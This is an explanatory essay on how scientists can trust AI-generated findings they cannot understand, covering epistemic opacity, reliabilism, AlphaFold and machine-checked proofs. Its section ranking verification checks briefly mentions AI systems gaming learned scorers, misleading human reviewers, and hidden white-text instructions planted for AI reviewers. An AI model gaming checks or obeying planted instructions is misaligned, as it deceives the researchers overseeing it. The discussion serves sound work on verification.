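# Overseeing AI-generated scientific findings that humans cannot independently understand

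## What is a scientific finding that humans cannot independently understand?

A scientific finding that humans cannot independently understand is a result that people can write down and perhaps use, but that nobody could have derived unaided or can follow from beginning to end. Such results nearly always come from computers. Examples include a protein's shape as predicted by a neural network and a mathematical proof millions of lines long. Philosophers were debating such results decades before current AI systems, when computers produced them by running simulations and checking map colorings, and much of the vocabulary comes from that debate.

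Researchers accept this kind of help largely because their instruments produce more data than they can handle. The detectors at the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, create far more data than anyone can store, and physicists use machine learning (software that works out its own rules from examples) to pick rare collisions out of common ones. *AI's black box problem* (Malone) cites a review which found that, without machine learning, the search for the Higgs boson would have needed between 15 and 125 percent more data to reach the same sensitivity. Astronomers who photograph black holes also have a backlog, and the images of the black hole M87* that appeared in 2025 are based on observations from 2021 (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*).

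In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) described an "anthropocentric predicament" in which people can use only their own abilities to evaluate scientific methods that exceed those abilities.

### Epistemic opacity

Humphreys's central term is epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a given time if X does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, which are roughly the steps that the justification of the result depends on. The process is essentially opaque to X if X could never know all of them because of the kind of creature X is.

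Most people who multiply two ten-digit numbers on a calculator do not follow the steps, but the calculation is not essentially opaque, because anyone with paper and a quarter of an hour could work through it. No person could work through every step of a large simulation. A supercomputer performs more than 10^15 arithmetic operations in a second, and a person checking one operation per second would need about thirty million years to follow them.

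Science has long included experiments that no one person fully understands, such as those run by thousand-person collaborations. Humphreys sees only a limited parallel with simulations, because somebody in a collaboration understands each part, whereas no group of people, however large, could in practice reproduce the steps of most simulations.

Opacity in this sense is always relative to someone. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) emphasizes this, and also interprets Humphreys's "impossible" as a practical limit set by time, money and computing power. On that reading, essential opacity may not be permanent, because the limits change as tools improve. San Pedro (2020), in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers the definition too narrow, and Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, holds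 that some opacity does not come from the person's limitations at all.

Climate models show why somebody might want a wider definition. Doboszewski and Elder quote the philosopher Eric Winsberg's remark that the people who build these models do not always fully understand which features account for their successes. Even someone who could follow every line of code and all the arithmetic might not understand this. Doboszewski and Elder also list sources of opacity that teaching or disclosure can fix, such as a user's lack of technical training or a company's secrecy. The hard cases are those where the computation is too complex for anyone to follow.

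### Why a trained network is opaque when its training is not

A neural network is a long formula containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. To set them, the training program feeds in an example, measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats. This procedure is well understood. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, observe that students in a first course on machine learning often have to write it themselves.

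Training produces a list of numbers, billions of them in a large model. Anyone with the file can read every number, so the network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, as *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) acknowledges. But nobody wrote the rule that the numbers jointly carry out, and reading them does not reveal it.

Duede and Davey illustrate the difference with the Four Color Theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 by reducing the problem to 1,834 cases, which a computer took over a month to check. The proof is too long for a person to check by hand, but Appel and Haken always knew what the computer was doing, because it was applying their method to each case on their list. Suppose instead that a neural network is trained to recognize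 four-colorable maps, never errs in testing, and passes all 1,834 cases in a minute. An observer could tell which map the network was processing, but not how it was classifying the map.

*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses a further possible obstacle, which Humphreys later called "representational opacity". The features that a network picks out need not correspond to any concept for which people have a word, so even a complete inspection of the network could turn up features that have no name.

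### Legibility

In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter defines the legibility problem as "the risk that AI-generated scientific knowledge becomes incompatible with human understanding". He distinguishes it from interpretability research, which tries to see what happens inside a neural network. His concern is whether people will understand, or be able to control, what the AI produces. Legibility is the degree to which people can grasp and use a finding.

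People can sometimes understand a finding without understanding the system that produced it, and the reverse also happens. A biologist can read a protein structure at a glance even if it came from an opaque neural network. The Four Color proof came from a transparent program, but nobody can check the whole proof by hand.

Carter compares the future of science to chess, where engines now play so far beyond people that grandmasters study and trust moves whose point they cannot fully explain. He expects AI systems to produce scientific results like these moves, perhaps stated in concepts that do not correspond to human ones or in a form that suits other AI systems better than human readers. He thinks the main risk is that good discoveries will be lost in a mass of output that no institution can make sense of.

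This is a forecast, and the analogy to chess understates how hard it would be to check AI findings in science. Carter notes that chess has fixed rules. A chess game also ends within hours in a result that nobody disputes, whereas it may take ten years to find out whether a proposed cancer drug works. Chess players can therefore learn to trust a move they can't explain by losing to it.

His other example is metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over seventy years although its mechanism is still not fully understood. Carter argues that metformin came from a long chain of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, and that AI discoveries may not. But metformin is also evidence against his stronger claim that discoveries nobody can interpret cannot be deployed, because doctors deployed it without understanding its mechanism. They needed to know what dose to give,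 to whom, and what the trials had found, and all of that was legible. Carter does say that legibility is a matter of degree, and metformin suggests that how much is needed depends on what people want to do with the finding.

### Four ways for a finding to be out of reach

Protein structures are the mildest case. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction system, predicts the position of each atom in a protein from its amino acid sequence. No one can follow the computation, but the output is an ordinary structural model of the kind biologists have used for decades, and it is specific enough for an experiment to contradict.

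With a machine-made proof, the output itself can be hard to understand. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Mathematicians and programmers from the Lean community certified it within a day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). There is no prose version, and one would run to some 60,000 pages, according to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All of the Lean code is open to inspection, but reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take about sixteen years. Even then, the reader might have verified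 every line without understanding any of the proof. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

Some outputs are short and checkable, but experts still do not understand them. A search program may propose an arrangement of lasers and mirrors for a detector that performs well in tests, while the physicists who build it cannot explain what many of the parts do. The Digital Speaker's *AI Designed a Physics Experiment So Bizarre, Thousands of Scientists Missed It* recounts that the physicist Mario Krenn was convinced one experiment his software had designed must be wrong, but it worked when a Chinese group built it. Metformin, a drug whose mechanism is still not fully understood, is an example that predates AI.

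Finally, there may be too many findings for people to check, even if a person with enough time might understand each one. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts claimed solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that the company had posed. *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results formalized in Lean out of 719 manuscripts. People would have to check the other 419 by reading them. One reader spending a week on each would need eight years, and no one reader is competent in all the fields involved. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

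These situations overlap but call for different remedies. More readers would help with the October manuscripts but would do little for Krenn's experiment. A shorter proof of the Riemann hypothesis would help number theorists but would not make AlphaFold easier to understand.

### What the finding claims

How much this matters depends on what the finding claims. Smidt (2026) notes in *Physics Is Different* that standards of evidence vary even within physics, and they vary more across the sciences.

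A prediction states what a measurement will show. The natural evidence for trusting it is a record of the model's earlier predictions on cases that were new to the model. A single correct prediction is weak evidence, and even a long record supports the model only on cases similar to those it covers.

People can settle a claim that a detector, a drug or a new alloy works by making it and trying it, without a theory of why it works. But the claim covers only that object, used for that purpose, for as long as people have observed it.

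Errors matter more in a proof than in a predictive model. A model that predicts correctly 99.99 percent of the time is excellent, but a 17-million-line proof with 99.99 percent of its lines sound would have 1,700 bad ones, and a single bad line can invalidate the proof. The proof must also establish the theorem people meant to prove. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

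Accurate prediction does not establish a causal explanation, which describes what would happen if somebody intervened. For example, a network might predict hospital deaths very well from whether patients are in intensive care, but moving those patients to another ward would not save them. To support a causal claim, researchers usually have to intervene and observe the result, or find circumstances that amount to an intervention.

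Much confusion comes from offering evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. This is part of the dispute over the Riemann proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. Whether or not the result is called a proof, the Lean check shows that the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't test whether anyone has learned why.

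### Scores, confidence and unfamiliar cases

People can judge an opaque model by comparing its predictions with the ground truth, which is the independently established answer. If a network predicts the shape of a protein and crystallographers then measure that shape with X-rays, their measurement is the ground truth, and the distance between the predicted and measured positions of the atoms is the model's error.

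Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the predictions are right. Suppose a model labels 200 compounds toxic, each with 90 percent confidence. The model is well calibrated if about 180 are toxic, and overconfident if only 120 are. Well-calibrated predictions can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

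Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which a model was trained or tested and the cases on which people use it. Suppose a model trained on lowland oaks estimates a tree's age from the thickness of its trunk, and a forester uses it on a mountain, where oaks grow more slowly. A mountain oak with a trunk as thick as an eighty-year-old lowland oak's might be a hundred and fifty years old, but the model will still estimate eighty, quite possibly with high confidence.

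The oaks also show that people who understand a method can catch its mistakes before they know the right answer, and can tell where to stop using it. If the forester had used a written rule that divided thickness by yearly growth, the assumed growth rate would have been visible, and anyone familiar with mountains would have objected to it. In a trained network, the same assumption is spread over thousands of weights, where no one can see it.

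The central question about such findings is what can replace understanding as a reason to trust them. One candidate is reproducibility, which David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, told Malone he considers more important than interpretability. That ranking is sensible for a particle collider, where other groups can rerun the analysis on fresh collisions. But reproducibility would not have helped the forester, who could have measured the same oak every morning for a year and got eighty each time.

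## Can a finding be justified when nobody can follow how it was reached?

Skeptics about opaque results can put their case in three lines:

1. People are justified in believing a result only if they can check the steps that support it.
2. Nobody can check all the steps of a large computation.
3. So nobody is justified in believing the result of a large computation.

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) traces this argument to Humphreys's idea of essential opacity and tries to refute it. The paper accepts that humans cannot check large computations, and rejects only the demand for such checking. Mathematicians cannot inspect every whole number either, but they prove statements about all of them using methods such as induction. Mathematicians must then explain why induction works, and scientists who use computers must likewise explain why their own methods work.

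Few philosophers accept the skeptical conclusion that a finding cannot be justified when nobody can follow how it was reached. That conclusion would rule out weather forecasts as well as predicted protein structures. Philosophers disagree about what can replace checking the steps.

### Discovery and justification

One answer is that the steps a network takes to reach a finding are often not what supports it. This answer rests on a distinction between the context of discovery, or how somebody arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, or the evidence for it. Philosophers usually trace the distinction to Hans Reichenbach in 1938. Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, illustrates it with the chemist August Kekulé, who said he got the idea that benzene is a ring from a dream about a snake with its tail in its mouth. The dream is neither evidence for the idea nor a reason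 to doubt it. Mizrahi also reports the philosopher Ronald Giere's suggestion that Reichenbach had a personal motive, which was to deny that a scientist's being Jewish had any bearing on whether a hypothesis was sound.

The philosopher Eamon Duede applies the distinction to neural networks in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. A network's opacity does no harm if researchers use the network to suggest a hypothesis and then support that hypothesis by other means, because the support doesn't depend on how the network works. But if they treat the output itself as the finding and believe it because the network produced it, the opacity leaves their justification incomplete.

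His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities and also by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature. A group of researchers suspected that the two were connected but had no idea how. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78 percent of the time, where guessing would have scored 25 percent. That persuaded them that there was a connection to find. They then measured how sensitive the network's error was to each input and found that three of the geometric quantities mattered most. From these the mathematicians built a new quantity, the "natural slope", and guessed a formula relating it to the signature. They constructed knots that broke the formula, revised it, and proved that for every knot K of the kind they were studying

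|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

where σ is the signature, vol and inj are two geometric measurements (the volume and the injectivity radius), and c is a fixed number. In words, twice the signature can differ from the slope only by an amount that the knot's geometry limits. The proof does not mention the network. If somebody deleted the network tomorrow, the theorem would be just as secure.

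Duede's other example is less clear-cut. Seismologists wanted to predict where an earthquake's aftershocks would occur. They scored each method by how often it rated a place that had an aftershock above one that had none, so guessing scores 0.5. The best existing theory scored 0.583 and a neural network scored 0.85. The researchers compared the network's maps with known physical quantities and found that three, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Geophysicists had not thought these quantities were relevant.

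But agreement with the network is evidence about earthquakes only if the network is right about earthquakes, so at this stage the justification still depends partly on the opaque model. The reasons to believe the revised theory are that, as Duede adds, it is consistent with basic physics and predicts better than the old one.

Duede's distinction also does not cover claims about candidates that are never tested. Suppose a network ranks ten thousand compounds and a laboratory tests the best fifty. The tests justify the laboratory's conclusions about those fifty, but it has rejected the other 9,950 on the ranking alone, and a good drug among them would go unnoticed.

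Mizrahi wants a stricter rule, under which scientists would use opaque systems only for discovery until somebody can explain how the systems work. One of his premises is that nobody can test or confirm an output without knowing how the system arrived at it. This seems wrong, and it seems to conflict with his own advice to test ideas from opaque systems by established methods. A crystallographer can compare a predicted protein structure with a measured one without knowing anything about neural networks. The harder problem is that crystallographers can't measure every protein. Duede cites protein structure prediction as a case where people treat the output as the finding, and he offers no solution to the opacity in such cases.

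### Reliability in place of understanding

Durán and Formanek offer an account of how such a finding can be justified. They start from reliabilism, the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If a good cup came from a reliable machine, the next cup will probably be good too, but if it came from a bad machine, it was luck. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism extends this view to computers. People are justified in believing the result of a reliable computation, and they can establish that the computation is reliable without following its steps.

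On Goldman's original view, a believer need not know that the process that produced the belief is reliable. Durán and Formanek think this is too lenient for scientists, so they add that anyone who vouches for a computation must have reasons to trust the methods used to assess it. Those methods need support too, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of support ends.

They name four grounds for calling a computation reliable. The strongest is verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation checks its results against measurements.

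The next is robustness analysis, which means checking whether quite different models give the same answer. Durán and Formanek's example is a pair of simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One followed individuals through a realistic network of contacts, and the other divided the population into regions linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the regional model predicted that it would reach 5 to 10 percent more of the population, because it assumed that people within a region mix evenly. Durán and Formanek conclude that researchers are justified in believing the predicted timing. This conclusion is a little hasty, since both simulations started from the same initial conditions, and a mistake there would have shifted both peaks together.

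The remaining grounds are track record and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek use "track record" to mean mainly the history of the techniques that go into a program, since programmers keep or drop techniques according to how well they have worked. Expert knowledge is the weakest ground in most fields, because experts can be idiosyncratic. It counts for more in climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

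The four grounds suit simulations better than neural networks. An airflow simulation is built on known equations, so people can verify that it follows them. AlphaFold was not given an equation for how proteins fold, because none is known. Verification can show that the software runs the network as designed, but not that what the network learned is correct. Trust in a network's findings therefore has to rest more on validation and past success.

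### When the next case is unlike the last

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that relying on past success alone, or "brute inductive consideration", is not enough. The record of neural networks in general is useless as evidence because researchers seldom publish their failed attempts. The record of a particular network is better, but it usually comes from test cases drawn at random from the same collection as the training cases. Training can also yield many networks that score equally well on such a test but behave very differently in use, and researchers cannot tell from the score which of these they have. In some fields, such as those where a few extreme events dominate, even a large test set will miss many of the unusual cases that matter. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (2025) makes a similar objection about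 generative AI, for which the novel settings are often the interesting ones.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) replies that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs across an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up, and not just a track record. People judge that propensity from many indicators besides the track record. Some are technical, such as performance on data unlike the training data. Others concern whether the program builds in sound scientific concepts and whether other scientists have replicated and debated its results.

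Durán uses a notorious study to show why a high accuracy score is not enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. By their measure it was about 95 percent accurate. To check that the network was not simply memorizing, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent. They also tried to allow for lighting, camera angle and clothing. This was careful work by ordinary technical standards, but Durán concludes that it gave them no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal, because what counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions that are not visible in a face.

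The example supports Durán's claim that accuracy and reliability are different, but it only partly answers Duede. People still have to estimate a propensity from cases they have seen, and they don't know the "appropriate range" when a network is applied to something new. Durán's indicators help most where there is already substantial science on the subject. He concedes that none of them is a guarantee and that he has no general rule for weighing one against another.

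### What the model has learned

No evidence supported the link that Wu and Zhang's network drew between the shape of a face and criminality. The philosopher Emily Sullivan calls this problem link uncertainty, and in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2019) she argues that it, rather than opacity, mainly limits how much people can understand about the world from a model. A network that classifies photographs of moles as cancerous or harmless is as opaque as one that infers people's sexual orientation from their faces. But dermatologists have long known that the look of a mole is related to whether it is cancerous, so the first network can add to what they understand about skin cancer. No comparable evidence supports the second, and its successes may come from grooming or from how people pose.

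Making the model understandable would not supply the missing justification. If Wu and Zhang had published a one-line formula that scored people by the distance between their eyes, anyone could have followed it, but it would still have provided no information about crime.

A weakness in Sullivan's argument is that evidence linking moles to cancer does not show that this network uses the moles. If dermatologists tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them, the network could be responding to the ruler. The background science would still be sound, but the network would have learned nothing about skin.

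Partly because of such worries, Kathleen Creel, another philosopher of science, thinks that scientists need transparency. She argues that it helps them explain results and detect artifacts, which are results that come from the method and not from the world. Creel distinguishes three kinds, which Duede summarizes. A program has algorithmic transparency if people know the general rules it follows, structural transparency if they know how the code carries out those rules, and run transparency if they know what happened in a particular run, down to the hardware. For their proof of the Four Color Theorem, Appel and Haken had the first two and lacked only run transparency for the month-long computation. A trained network is nearly the reverse, because an engineer can record every multiplication in a run, but nobody can state the general rule that those multiplications carry out.

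Algorithmic transparency would immediately show that the model relies on the ruler. Researchers could also find this out without transparency by covering up the ruler in a few hundred photographs and checking whether the model's answers change, but somebody has to think of the ruler first. Scientists who know their subject well can list the likely artifacts and test for them from outside. Creel's case for looking inside the model is much stronger where scientists lack that knowledge.

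### Who answers for the result?

Scientists rarely have all the evidence for what they believe. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from an argument the philosopher John Hardwig made in the 1980s. Modern research is done by teams whose members cannot check one another's contributions, so they have to trust each other, and that trust is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". This trust is more than reliance because it can be betrayed. A colleague who invents data betrays the people who trusted them, whereas a rope that breaks only lets the climber down. Only an agent who can answer for their actions can be trusted in this way.

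Scientists also depend on instruments that they do not understand. According to Koskinen, the usual view is that this is acceptable as long as somebody else understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. A biologist who cannot explain her microscope is trusting the engineers who built it. With an essentially opaque network, nobody can fill that role, because no one, including the developers, knows everything relevant about how it reaches its results. Her example is a small printed patch of jumbled colors that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to fool image classifiers. When the patch is placed in almost any scene, the classifiers label the picture a toaster. No developer could have taken responsibility for such a weakness before somebody found it.

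Koskinen claims that the accepted account of how science manages dependence does not cover such systems, but she does not conclude that scientists should stop using them. She thinks Durán and Formanek describe current practice well but leave out trust and responsibility.

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024), Peters replies that Koskinen asks too much of responsibility. Taking responsibility for a system could mean understanding everything relevant inside it, or designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it works reliably. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, even though they don't understand the child's brain. Koskinen also notes that researchers cannot fully inspect their own minds, so if responsibility required the first kind of understanding, nobody could take responsibility even for their own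 conclusions. Peters also worries that her view would give developers an excuse to avoid responsibility. After she responded, he defended his position again in *Living with Uncertainty*.

The child is a poor example, because parents who pay for a broken window are not vouching for the truth of anything the child says, and scientists need each other to vouch for claims. The comparison with researchers' own minds is better. Koskinen answers that a human claim needs a public justification that others can scrutinize, whatever went on in the claimant's head. Peters objects that the reasons people give are often rationalizations after the fact. Even if they are, a rationalization can still be a sound argument, and colleagues can check it. With a bare prediction, they can check only whether it comes true.

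Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2, the version of AlphaFold behind most of the protein predictions in use, as a counterexample. Biologists depend on it although nobody can vouch for what it learned. Ortmann argues that whether this reliance is justified depends on whether tests have convincingly established the model's reliability for a given use, and whether the researchers who ran those tests deserve trust. This keeps most of what Koskinen wanted, because there are still people whose honesty and care matter and whom others can hold to account, though for the tests rather than for how the model works.

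Their answer applies only to the kinds of cases that were tested. An engineer who understands a microscope can say how it will behave with an unfamiliar specimen, but a researcher who scored AlphaFold2 on one set of proteins has to argue separately that the next protein is similar enough for the results to apply. So Koskinen is right that something is missing, although it may not be needed for well-tested uses.

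### Does AlphaFold produce knowledge?

By 2020 biologists had measured the structures of some 170,000 proteins. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million, over a thousand for every one in that collection. Researchers take structures from its database and build on them, generally without measuring them first. In a 2025 preprint, Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, asks whether science can be said to know these structures. She sets out three claims that each look plausible but cannot all be true:

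1. AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
2. An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque, meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they can derive its return from the laws of motion. AlphaFold's users know how often it is right, but they cannot derive its predictions in this way. Zakharova compares them to someone who holds a lottery ticket and knows the odds. That person has excellent grounds for expecting to lose, yet does not know that this ticket will lose. She also imagines a guru who has a fine record of predicting Nobel Prize-worthy discoveries, but to whom nobody would give the prizes.

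For this reason she finds computational reliabilism insufficient. It explains why people may trust AlphaFold in general, but not how one particular untested structure could count as scientific knowledge. She proposes giving up the ban on strong opacity. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that something can be scientific knowledge without being in any scientist's mind. AlphaFold may have found a principle of protein folding that no one can extract from it, and on her view that principle could count as scientific knowledge.

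This solution depends on AlphaFold containing such a principle, which is far from established. Shi-Jie Chen and colleagues, whom Mizrahi quotes, think that AlphaFold draws on patterns in already folded proteins and bypasses the folding process. Duede likewise sees no good reason yet to assume that trained networks contain general rules that people could understand. If AlphaFold works by matching patterns, its untested predictions are not knowledge by Zakharova's own standard, however accurate they are.

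Biologists may not need to care whether a predicted protein structure counts as knowledge. Someone choosing which of two proteins to study can sensibly act on a prediction that is very probably right, just as someone with a lottery ticket can sensibly plan on not winning. Whether the prediction counts as knowledge matters more when the structure enters a textbook or database and later readers can no longer tell that it was predicted rather than measured.

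### Instruments, experts and medicines

People who defend opaque models often point out that scientists have always relied on things they did not understand. Duede notes that alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH, and that Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody in his day could properly explain refraction. Duede argues that the users of such tools were justified because a stable physical process connected what they were observing to the reading. Mercury expands when it gets warmer, whether or not anyone knows why, so a thermometer can be trusted within the limits that experiments have established.

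A trained network is stable too, in that the same input generally gives the same output. But no physical process ties its output to the protein or the earthquake the way heat moves the mercury in a thermometer. The network uses a learned formula, and no law of nature keeps that formula accurate on a new kind of input. Simulations are instruments that also depend on formulas, but people chose those formulas for reasons they can state, so they have some idea of where the formulas will fail.

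Human experts are opaque in their own way, and laypeople are often right to defer to them. Duede explains this by saying that experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim. A structural biologist can lay out the measurements behind a proposed structure, and a colleague may spot an error in them. AlphaFold supplies coordinates without an argument. A language model will supply an argument when asked, but that argument might not describe how the model reached its answer. Readers can still judge the argument on its merits, and if it holds up, they have a reason to believe the conclusion without relying on the model.

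Medicines look like the most promising comparison, since doctors prescribed metformin for decades without a full account of how it works. Their justification came from trials of metformin itself. In a trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others and compare the results, which supports a causal claim about one unchanging molecule in patients like those in the trial. It does not establish that the next patient will benefit. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* makes this point about paracetamol, whose mechanism is also unclear: scientists know that it reduces fever, but not that it will work on a given occasion. With metformin, the doctor can check by measuring the patient's blood sugar a few weeks later.

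The comparison therefore works for a single finding that people have tested. If an AI system proposes a compound and the compound does well in trials, its use is justified in the same way as metformin's, even though an AI system proposed it. The comparison fails when people use it to defend the system itself. AlphaFold is more like a factory that has made 200 million different pills, of which people have tried a sample. Good results from the sample would be encouraging, but no doctor would prescribe an untried pill because of them.

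Drug researchers can use a predicted protein structure that nobody has tested, because they test the molecules they design from it before any patient takes one. Those tests protect patients, but they are a poor check on the structure. A molecule can fail for many reasons besides a wrong structure, so the researchers may never learn that the prediction was wrong.

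## How can a claim be checked without being understood?

Anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them, without knowing how they were found. Finding them from 8,051 alone takes longer, because it means trying one divisor after another. When the product of two very large primes has a thousand digits, a computer can still multiply the primes in an instant, but no published method can find them from the product in a reasonable time.

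People who cannot follow how an AI system reached an answer can sometimes test the answer in the same way, if they have evidence that makes the test easy, as the pair of factors does. Cryptographers call such evidence a certificate, and lecture notes from MIT compare certificates to the formal proofs that the proof checker Lean verifies.

Many claims have no such certificate. A delivery company can confirm that a route through sixty towns is 2,000 kilometers long by adding up the distances, but to confirm that no shorter route exists, it has to rule out all the others. If an AI system predicts the result of a clinical trial, people can check the prediction only by running the trial. Ordinary mathematical proofs, written in prose, are also hard to check. When an OpenAI model attempted ten research-level problems in February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that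 "correctness is hard to establish without expert review".

Finding a proof can also now cost less than having an expert read it carefully. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems. Its paper *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that the computing needed to find all ten would cost about $2,000 at the rates OpenAI charges for an existing model. That is about $200 per problem, which would not pay an expert to spend a week reading a proof.

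### A ranking of checks

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank eight kinds of check by soundness and resistance to gaming. A check is sound if passing it guarantees that the claim is true, and resistant to gaming if it is hard for an AI system to pass without being right.

| Check, strongest first | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | Whether the formal statement says what people meant |
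| Executable test | The program or formula gives the right output on the cases tried | Other cases, and whether the output is right for the right reason |
| Physical experiment or simulator | This sample, measured or simulated in this way, has this property | Why it does, and what happens under other conditions |
| Citation of a source | The source exists and contains the evidence | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
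| Learned scoring model | The claim looks like claims that deserved high scores in training | Whether the claim exploits a weakness in the scorer |
| Human expert's judgment | A knowledgeable person found no mistake | Mistakes in whatever that person did not see |
| Agreement among AI agents, or logs of their work | The agents gave the same answer, or left a record | Whether they all made the same mistake |
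| A model's own opinion | The model rates the claim highly | Whether the claim is true |

An executable test runs a program or formula and compares the output with a known answer. Suppose an AI system uses measurements of small pendulum swings to search for a formula for how long a swing takes. A formula that ignores the width of the swing will pass every further test on small swings, where width hardly matters, but fail on wide ones. Ding and colleagues note more generally that a formula that fits the data may be only one of many that do.

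An advantage of physical experiments is that a model's confidence cannot affect the results. Ding and colleagues describe a robotic laboratory that varies the composition of thin films and measures how well each carries electric charge. If the model expects a film to perform well but it measures poorly, the laboratory discards it. But each measurement applies only to the sample tested, and the instruments can detect only what their builders designed them to detect. If a language model running the laboratory also explains why a film performed well, the measurement does not test the explanation.

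A requirement to cite evidence is easier to satisfy, because the evidence can be real even if the claim is wrong. For example, an AI system that reads chest X-rays may point to a real shadow on the lung and still name the wrong disease. A scoring model trained to tell good answers from bad has weaknesses that another model can find by trial and error. Human reviewers can miss faults in the parts of the work they don't see. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which people guided a coding agent after seeing only what its programs displayed. The agent never completed a full task, because the faults were in code the people had not seen. It made progress again once they could see the code.

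The lowest-ranked check is to have a language model judge a claim, often one it made itself. These models tend to favor longer answers and answers like their own, and they may share the errors of the model they are judging. An author can also hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a manuscript, for example as white text on a white page.

Ding and colleagues also rank the confidence scores of systems like AlphaFold near the bottom, because such a score is the model's estimate of its own reliability. This is a little harsh, because if biologists have compared thousands of scores with measured structures and found them well calibrated, those measurements are also evidence that the next score is reliable, provided the protein is similar to those already tested.

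The order of the ranking is also doubtful in places. A specialist who works through an argument line by line checks more than someone who confirms that its references exist, yet the specialist ranks two places lower. The stated reason is that an AI system can mislead a person. Simulators share a place with experiments, although a simulator is only as accurate as its equations. The list makes more sense as a ranking of how hard each check is to fool than of how much people learn from it.

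A single AI system usually makes several claims that need different checks. One that directs telescopes may claim that a spot in the sky is worth observing, which the next observation will settle. It may also claim to know what the light from that spot means, but nothing in its routine tests this. Ding and colleagues warn that the untested claim tends to gain credibility from the well-checked one. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes that every result come with a statement of the stronger claim that the evidence does not support. A robotic laboratory could then report that it had made its target materials by the stated criteria but had not shown them to be new or ready for use.

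Most AI research systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed depend on the weaker checks, and many come with public code but not the records a reader would need to verify their claims. Theorem-proving systems are trustworthy mainly because mathematics has a sound check that takes little effort to run, which few other fields have.

### What a proof checker certifies

A formal proof breaks an argument into small steps, each applying a fixed rule of logic. Lean's kernel, its core program, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone finds it enlightening.

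The kernel checks the proof against a formal statement of the theorem, but people have to judge whether that statement is the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A formal version that says "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts this version as a meaningful statement.

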